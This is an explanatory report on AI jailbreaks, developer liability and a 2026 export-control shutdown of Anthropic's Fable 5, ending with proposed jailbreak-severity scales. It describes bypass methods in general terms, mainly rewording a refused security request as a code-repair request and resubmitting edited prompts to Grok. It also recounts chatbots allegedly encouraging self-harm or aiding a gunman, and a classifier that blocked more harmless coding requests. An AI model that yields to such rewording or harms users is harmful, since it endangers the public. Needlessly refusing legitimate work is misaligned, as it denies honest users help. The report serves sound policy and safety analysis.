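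Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a business with creators, providers and end users. The group resold access to the altered service, along with instructions for making forbidden material such as sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name some of the people it accused of developing the tools. They were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

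Microsoft relied on four federal laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits breaking into computers.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works.
- The Lanham Act protects trademarks.
- The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act covers groups that commit a pattern of crimes.

It added claims under Virginia law for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property) and tortious interference (wrongly disrupting someone's contracts or business), Tech Monitor reports.

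Congress did not write any of these statutes with jailbreaks in mind. The computer fraud claim is easy to understand because the defendants allegedly used stolen keys. It would be harder to bring against a paying customer who typed a jailbreak into his own account, because Microsoft had given him access. Against that customer, Microsoft would depend more on its terms of use, which also prohibit bypassing the safeguards.

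The suit had practical benefits before any judgment. Microsoft canceled the stolen credentials and seized websites and servers that the group used, which also gave it evidence. These early benefits matter when defendants live abroad and may never appear in court or pay damages. Pursuing sellers also makes sense because one person who can defeat a safeguard may serve many customers who can't.

### Raine v. OpenAI

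Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with his studies, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In August 2025, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son to harm himself and told him how.

The parents say that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI should have warned of the dangers. They base both claims on negligence and, in the alternative, on strict liability, which would not require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. They are also suing for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

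OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It pointed out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. The terms also tell users not to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it.

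The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

According to Storyboard18, the parents say in their complaint that Adam got around the safeguards, so the two sides agree on that point. OpenAI treats this as his breach of the rules, while the parents consider it part of what was wrong with the product, because a boy in crisis could do it.

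The parents' view is more persuasive on this point. Safeguards against self-harm exist to protect the user, like the guard on Luis Liriano's meat grinder, whereas safeguards against cybercrime exist to stop the user. Some people in a suicidal crisis will try to get past a safeguard, so one that works only for users who accept the first refusal fails to protect many of those most at risk.

The 100 referrals could help OpenAI by showing that it had safeguards and that these often worked. They could also help the parents, because they suggest that OpenAI's system detected the danger 100 times, and a jury might ask why the conversations continued. After the parents sued, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. This shows that a stricter rule was possible, but courts often limit how far a jury may treat a later fix as proof of earlier fault.

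The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The suits raise common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, but coordinating them does not decide any of those questions. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

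An earlier case against another chatbot company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, offers only limited guidance. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The parties settled before the court could decide whether the claims were right, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

### Victims who never used ChatGPT

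OpenAI can say that Adam Raine accepted its terms, but it can't say the same of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Lawyers for the two estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. They object to ChatGPT going along with him, so the case doesn't depend on a jailbreak.

Her estate sued in a California state court, and his sued in a federal one. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal case merely because the state case was under way, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death.

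The victims were also third parties in the Florida State University case, in which a gunman killed two people and injured others on April 17, 2025. State authorities later disclosed that ChatGPT had answered his questions about timing, location and weapons. In May 2026, the widow of one of those killed sued OpenAI, as Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She argues that the company released ChatGPT without adequate safeguards and that the chatbot advised the gunman on carrying out the attack. Two more people filed federal suits in July.

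According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*, OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. OpenAI hasn't relied on the argument that the shooter defeated its safeguards. On that account, the model complied because nothing in his questions triggered a refusal.

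Unlike SB 1047, tort law has no fixed exclusion for public information, but whether the information was public still matters to causation. If the gunman would have learned the same things from a search engine and acted the same way, better safeguards would not have saved anyone. The plaintiffs can answer that a search engine returns pages, whereas ChatGPT processed the questions together and may have had enough context to identify a plan. Much will depend on how openly he revealed his purpose, which a jury could judge by reading the conversations.

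Florida opened a criminal investigation and, in June 2026, sued OpenAI and Altman in state court. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses them of failing to warn users, marketing ChatGPT as safe, and aiding and abetting mass shooters. The last accusation looks hardest to prove, because aiding and abetting usually requires knowing about the wrongdoing, and a company whose software answers automatically may not learn of a conversation until after the attack.

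### The pictures made with Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, used the chatbot Grok to undress or sexualize real people in photographs. Grok's developer was xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

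Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15 over photographs of her that Grok had altered, some taken when she was a child, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). A class action followed later that month for other people whose pictures Grok had altered. Its lawyers argue that Grok is defective because it makes and publishes such images, according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. They also say that xAI responded to the outcry by limiting the feature to paying subscribers. CyberScoop reports their claim that users flooded Grok with requests and that it fulfilled them.

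In March, Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm representing minors, made the more serious allegation that xAI deliberately designed Grok to make sexual content, advertised a "Spicy Mode", and told the model to assume good intent when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl". The firm also says xAI left out protections that every other major AI company uses. These are a plaintiff's claims, and xAI may contest them. If they are true, the users were mostly doing what the product allowed and had little to bypass.

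xAI has pointed to the users, and it has sued one of them. It accuses him of breaking its terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. The company says that Grok refused on "numerous occasions", but that he kept submitting edited requests to get around the safeguards, as Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* contrasts this with Microsoft's case, since there is no evidence that the man hacked Grok or stole access to it.

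If xAI's account is right, this user bypassed a safeguard, and he is plainly to blame for what he made. But the account may hurt xAI in its other cases. The victims' lawyers can quote it to show that a person with no special access could get past Grok's protections by rewording his requests, and that xAI did not stop him in time despite the refusals.

xAI has also tried to use its terms against the victims. St. Clair had asked Grok to delete the images, and xAI argued that her dealings with the chatbot bound her to terms that send lawsuits to Texas. Her lawyer replied that she had little choice but to ask, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. In a separate case in San Jose, xAI invoked a similar clause in X's terms, although one of the plaintiffs is not alleged to have used X at all. She says that her father altered childhood pictures of her, KQED reports.

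Victims of fake images may have difficulty bringing product liability claims in New York. In December 2025, a federal court there dismissed such claims over online gambling because the state's law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq. A fake image can do great harm without causing one, so plaintiffs there may do better with claims based on privacy or harassment.

### When misuse is a good defense

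A developer's terms of use are a weak basis for blaming the user. They can justify closing an account or suing the person who broke them, but the people shot in Florida never agreed to them. A rule against bypassing safeguards also shows that the developer expected somebody to try, which weakens OpenAI's description of Adam Raine's conduct as "unforeseeable". Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse relieves a manufacturer of all responsibility only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Less unusual misuse may still reduce the damages of a victim who misused the product.

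The defense is much stronger when it rests on the care the company took. A company attacked by a group like the one Microsoft described, which used stolen keys and custom software, could argue convincingly that it had taken sensible precautions. Its case would be stronger if it had detected the attack quickly and could prove that it fixed the weakness.

A developer's defence that a user bypassed its safeguards gets weaker the easier they are to bypass. If an ordinary user can get past a safeguard in a few minutes by asking again, and comparable models refuse the same requests, that is evidence that the safeguard was badly designed. The developer's knowledge matters too. One surprising failure may be excusable, but thousands of similar images in a day should alert a company that hosts the model and can change it.

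Records of refusals need careful reading for the same reason. They show that a safeguard existed, but even a good safeguard will probably fail eventually if users can retry without limit. A developer that cites its refusals should therefore expect questions about what it did after repeated ones.

Guardrails that are easy to bypass can also support a claim unrelated to defective design. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints describe some of its guardrails as easy to circumvent. The states can use this weakness as evidence that OpenAI told parents its product was safer than it was, and for that claim they don't have to show that a particular jailbreak caused a particular injury.

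## The US government takes a model offline over one jailbreak (June 2026)

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, a day after Amazon warned officials of a jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public access to one of them, Claude Fable 5, resumed on July 1. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

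### The release

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On the same day it gave trusted organizations Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

The safeguards on Fable 5 were supposed to keep those skills from the public. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 would answer instead, as it did for most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said at the launch that this affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that some of the blocked requests would be harmless.

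Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief first test. Anthropic warned that it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the upcoming release several times and that they had not objected, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

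### What the bypass produced

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, gave Fable 5 some open-source code with publicly known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they reworded the request. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and wrote about it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

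A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker could also use it as a starting point.

Anthropic later tried the same tasks on less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

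If this comparison is right, the answers in Amazon's report would have given an attacker almost nothing new. The comparison is weaker evidence that the technique itself was harmless, because Amazon had used known and planted flaws, which lesser models can also find. A harder test would have applied the technique to code with flaws that only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its published comparison doesn't include such a test.

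### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those from other companies.

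Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who gave a different account of how this began, saying the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday morning, Bessent met with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others. A White House official told Politico that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof." Officials then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

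At 1 p.m. Eastern, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios' source at the company. The government cited a national security threat but gave no details. In three calls with senior officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but he did not agree to withdraw the model. A senior White House official said that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision."

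The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

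The two sides still disagree about the calls. The senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that there had only been a deadline. All of these sources are anonymous and have a side to defend. They agree that officials wanted the models taken offline that day and that Amodei did not consent. It is unclear from their accounts whether officials told Anthropic enough for it to fix the weakness that afternoon.

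The government may also have had reasons besides the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used it, although the basis for the suspicion was unclear, according to Nolan. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. In March, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The *Washington Post*, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that officials had also lost trust in how Anthropic chose the organizations that could use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may have triggered an order that some officials already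 wanted.

### Sacks's argument

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, defended the order on X on June 13. He regarded Fable as Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would have the hacking abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. He argued that a bypass letting people use a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

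Sacks held Anthropic responsible for fixing the weakness. He wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. He accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He also denied that the order was related to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

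The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* made a more careful version of this argument. Anthropic had decided the model was too risky to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, releasing the model would create a foreseeable danger, perhaps one large enough that the government would step in if it came from any other technology.

Sacks was right that the two products share a model. The security expert Alex Stamos pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that Anthropic had also retrained Fable to refuse offensive work, so Fable may still refuse a request that gets past the classifier. But that training is also a guardrail that people can jailbreak.

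The weak point in Sacks's argument is that it treats one failed guardrail as access to all of Mythos, when a jailbreak exposes only the abilities it unlocks. Mythos was worrying mainly because it could find several flaws by itself and combine them into an attack. By Moussouris's account, reported in *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), Amazon's technique did not unlock that ability. Sacks would have had a much stronger case if the researchers had found a universal jailbreak.

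Officials had some reason to act before they knew this. Anthropic had spent two months telling them how dangerous Mythos was, and they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of its technology to those of a nuclear bomb. Politico reported that his refusal to take the model down baffled them. If the jailbreak had turned out to be universal, a weekend offline would have been well worth it to avoid a wave of attacks. This is a good argument for a short pause while experts examine the evidence, but it gets weaker each day the model stays offline.

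### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic answered in a statement on the night of the order. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already publicly known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

Anthropic believed that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

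An administration official partly answered the claim about the whole industry, telling Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A rule limited to models at that level would not have affected most releases in June 2026. But rival models were improving quickly, and they would have narrow jailbreaks too when they reached that level, so the rule would then have stopped their release as well.

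Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after blocking the universal jailbreaks that UK testers had found in it. These releases don't refute Anthropic's prediction, because the government gave up the strict rule, if it ever had one, when it let Fable return.

### What security experts said

Moussouris thought Amazon had found no real bypass. Programmers who defend software need a model to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests to confirm that they work. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse for defense, and that attackers could use foreign and open-weight models anyway.

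Moussouris had seen export rules cause this problem before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added restrictions on "intrusion software." The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report security flaws or respond to attacks. She was one of the experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals had signed it by June 15. According to Kahn, they wrote that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. The signers disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all, but they agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation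 and open, democratic rule-making, as iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

The letter is good evidence that defenders valued these models, but it provides little evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic had picked her, and an administration source dismissed her as a "radical Democrat," according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. She also sat on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees.

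The government has not published a technical analysis to compare with hers. The National Security Agency may have seen something in Amazon's findings that she missed, but nobody outside the government can check.

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass.

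On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos came back before Fable, even though it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the models, since Anthropic gave Mythos only to organizations it had vetted, while anybody could sign up for Fable.

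Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. It blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time and passed those requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate.

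A persistent attacker could still get past the classifier eventually, but Anthropic said the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Few people who ask for help with faulty code are attackers, so even a low error rate affects mostly honest users. As a hypothetical example, if programmers sent a million such requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 200, then 5,000 harmless requests a day would go to a weaker model.

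Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would weaken the model for defense. She was right about the second point. The classifier did stop the technique, so she was wrong about the first if she meant that nobody could block it. The next technique would need another fix because, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* pointed out, the filter only intercepted one way of asking and Fable could still find the same flaws.

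Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks and staff for joint research. It invited researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable through HackerOne, a service for disclosing security flaws. These measures may do more for security than the filter, because they could help against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

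### An order without a published standard

The government never said how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify taking a model offline. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

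Legal scholars disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the authority plausible but the facts murky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. The rules apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner, but Fable's users receive answers, not the model's parameters or source code. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted foreigners from every country. A lawsuit filed on June 23 raised similar objections, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

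In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 argued that a regulator might demand a model nobody could jailbreak. The final bill made no such demand, but federal officials came close to making one in June 2026, without a new law. They then settled for a filter against one technique, although the company said openly that it expected more jailbreaks.

The episode does much less to support their case against having a statute. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court before stopping a release. Anthropic could have presented its test results and its comparison with weaker models, and the court would have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. A bypass that found minor flaws would probably not have been enough to stop the release. Instead, by its own account, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that nobody had described in writing.

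The two sides of the 2024 dispute had also partly switched positions. Sacks, a firm opponent of AI regulation, now argued that a developer should not offer a dangerous model it can't secure, much as Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in defending SB 1047. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill and later briefly served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish." Nolan reported that Ball couldn't tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

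Supporters of regulation had said in 2024 that developers must plan for jailbreaks. Anthropic had done so, with layered safeguards, stored records and staff who could train a new classifier within weeks. But it had no agreement with the government about what would happen to the model during an investigation of a reported jailbreak. Such an agreement would have to settle how much evidence justifies a pause, how long the pause can last, and how much imperfection in a model's safeguards is acceptable. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) identified the last of these questions as unresolved.

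Unwritten rules may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic what they had found, as a developer would want, and the model was offline within days. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had tools to restrict their models if they did not.

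## Rating how serious a jailbreak is (July to December 2026)

When the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline, it and Anthropic had no agreed way to discuss how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft scale in early July, and the Frontier Model Forum released a similar one in November. Both scales apply only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and give the most weight to what a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't.

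The closest precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem people can never fully solve needs a standard measure of severity, and that the software industry took two decades to learn this.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic calls its scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google were also working on it, so the company whose report had led to the shutdown helped write the scale.

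A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners and public hacking software. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
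- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score zero.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak that few people know how to operate could still greatly help an experienced hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model reports fifty flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs the expertise to identify the real ones.

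The rater adds up the four scores to get a level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and easy to use. Otherwise, Anthropic may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. It may raise the level, for example, if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

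The ban on lowering a level stops a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away, but it doesn't stop a developer from scoring the axes too low. The most important decision is whether the capability gain is zero, and that depends on a judgment about what other tools can do.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates this judgment with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, a jailbroken model finds it that month, when no other tool can. The jailbreak gets a high rating because it gives the attacker a way into systems that nobody yet knows how to defend.

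Anthropic then imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell today. The model does the same thing as in the earlier case, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

That is a sensible way to rate the answer, but it can understate how serious the technique is. Someone who gets a model to find Log4Shell today has also shown that the model will look for flaws when it is supposed to refuse, and its next search might find one nobody knows about. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably score zero on this scale, which may understate the seriousness of that technique too.

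Anthropic uses the same baseline to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. The classifiers are supposed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As competing models improve, Fable 5 should therefore refuse fewer searches.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has four components, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope measure how severe a jailbreak is, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely someone is to use it. The combined rating runs from low to critical, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware.

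| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large boost to experts | 3: abilities close to those of the model without safeguards |
| Zero for breadth or scope | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for a single action or target |
| Easiest to use | The model does most of the work | A novice can launch an automated attack with little effort |
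| Hardest to find | Needs months of specialist work, or is confidential | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can be. A jailbreak that adds no new capability can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find, and a very large gain presumably keeps the rating up even if the technique is hard to use. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic to knock it offline. Criminals already sell such attacks, so a jailbreak that only helps launch an equivalent one scores zero for capability gain. It could score higher if the model helped launch a better attack than those for sale.

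The Forum stresses that developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, using their usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

The definition of the top score needs work. If a jailbreak removes every safeguard from a mediocre model, the attacker gets everything the model can do, which fits a three, but no more than other tools offer, which fits a zero. The Forum can still settle such questions, as it is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports that the Forum also plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

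0DIN, which runs a bounty program for flaws in AI models, has an older scale that rates a jailbreak as more serious the more models and companies it affects, according to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. By March 2026, 0DIN was using the scale to sort hundreds of submissions a month, according to its *JEF Framework Expansion*.

0DIN's measure shows a gap in the newer scales. If one technique worked on every leading model, each developer might score the capability gain as zero because attackers could get the same help from its competitors' models, although few jailbreaks would be more dangerous. Raters could avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with the help attackers can get without one. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it is unclear whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts. SB 1047's drafters had faced a similar problem, and didn't let a developer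 excuse its model's answer on the grounds that another covered model would give the same one.

### What a rising baseline hides

Comparing the help a jailbreak gives with what existing tools offer is still a good way to decide whether to take a model offline. If an attacker can get the same help from a free scanner, withdrawing the model takes a useful product from its customers and protects nobody. An official with a rating could also see what the disagreement was about and ask for a test of that point before ordering a shutdown.

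But the baseline changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that an ability that is advanced today may become commonplace later. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published a year before its rating framework, also described the choice of baseline as an open question.

Suppose that in January only one model can write a new kind of destructive program, and a jailbreak that gets it to do so receives a high rating. By June, three open-weight models can write the same program for anyone who asks, so the rating falls to zero. The public is in more danger in June than in January, even though the jailbreak matters less. A government can use the rating to judge whether fixing one model would help, but by June it more urgently needs to know how well hospitals and power companies can withstand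 the attack, which the rating doesn't measure.

A rising baseline also gives developers less reason to be careful. When one developer has weak safeguards, dangerous help becomes easier to get, which lowers the ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. If each company measured itself against the weakest of the others, they could all report low ratings while the overall risk grew.

### Who does the scoring

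The companies whose models will receive these ratings wrote both scales. It makes sense to involve them because they know the most about jailbreaks, but they also have a reason to want low scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, developers listen to the findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for fixes.

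The two writers support Anthropic's draft and want other developers to help extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to publish how often it did so.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed giving the job of rating jailbreaks to the government instead. The Washington think tank published the plan on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it. They would consider how universal the attack was, how dangerous the unlocked content was, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

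CNAS would also rate a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. Neither company scale scores depth separately. In tests of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to longer work by an agent. The single-exchange version would have been much less useful to a criminal for network attacks, which take many steps.

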